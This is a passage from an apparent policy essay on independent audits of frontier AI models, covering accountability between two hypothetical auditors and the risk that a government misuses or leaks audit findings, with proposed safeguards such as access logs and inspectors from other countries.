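Separate reports reduce the temptation because Cedar's report can embarrass Birch. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and list everyone who worked on it, so at least one named person must answer for it. The illustrative regime could go further by assigning each major risk to a named auditor, who would have to state in the report if nobody had examined it. Otherwise both auditors might skip an internal model, each assuming the other was testing it.

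### The government as a source of capture and leaks

A government that uses these audits has a stake in their results. It may want a lenient verdict on a model that its agencies use, or a harsh one on a lab that has refused to work with it. An intelligence service that learned of a weakness in a model might prefer exploiting it to having the lab fix it.

The US arrangements give labs some reason to worry. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems, and wanted the White House to publish the framework for its reviews. Neither fact shows that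 anyone has misused an audit, but outsiders can't check for misuse if the rules are secret.

UN weapons inspectors in Iraq lost credibility when their work became entangled with American intelligence gathering. An AI law could prohibit agencies from using audit findings for spying, military planning or contract negotiations, and require a log of every official who opens a report. A lab would have trouble proving that an agency had broken such a rule, so the government should receive only what it needs to decide on a release. Birch and Cedar should also be able to publish their verdicts without the government's consent.

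These rules would be hard to enforce against an intelligence agency in the same government. For the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits may need representatives from several jurisdictions. Inspectors from a second country would make it harder for one government to bury or distort a finding, but would also give their own government a chance to steal what they saw. To limit that risk, they could examine test results and logs on site without handling the weights, although Alder's own government might refuse even that.
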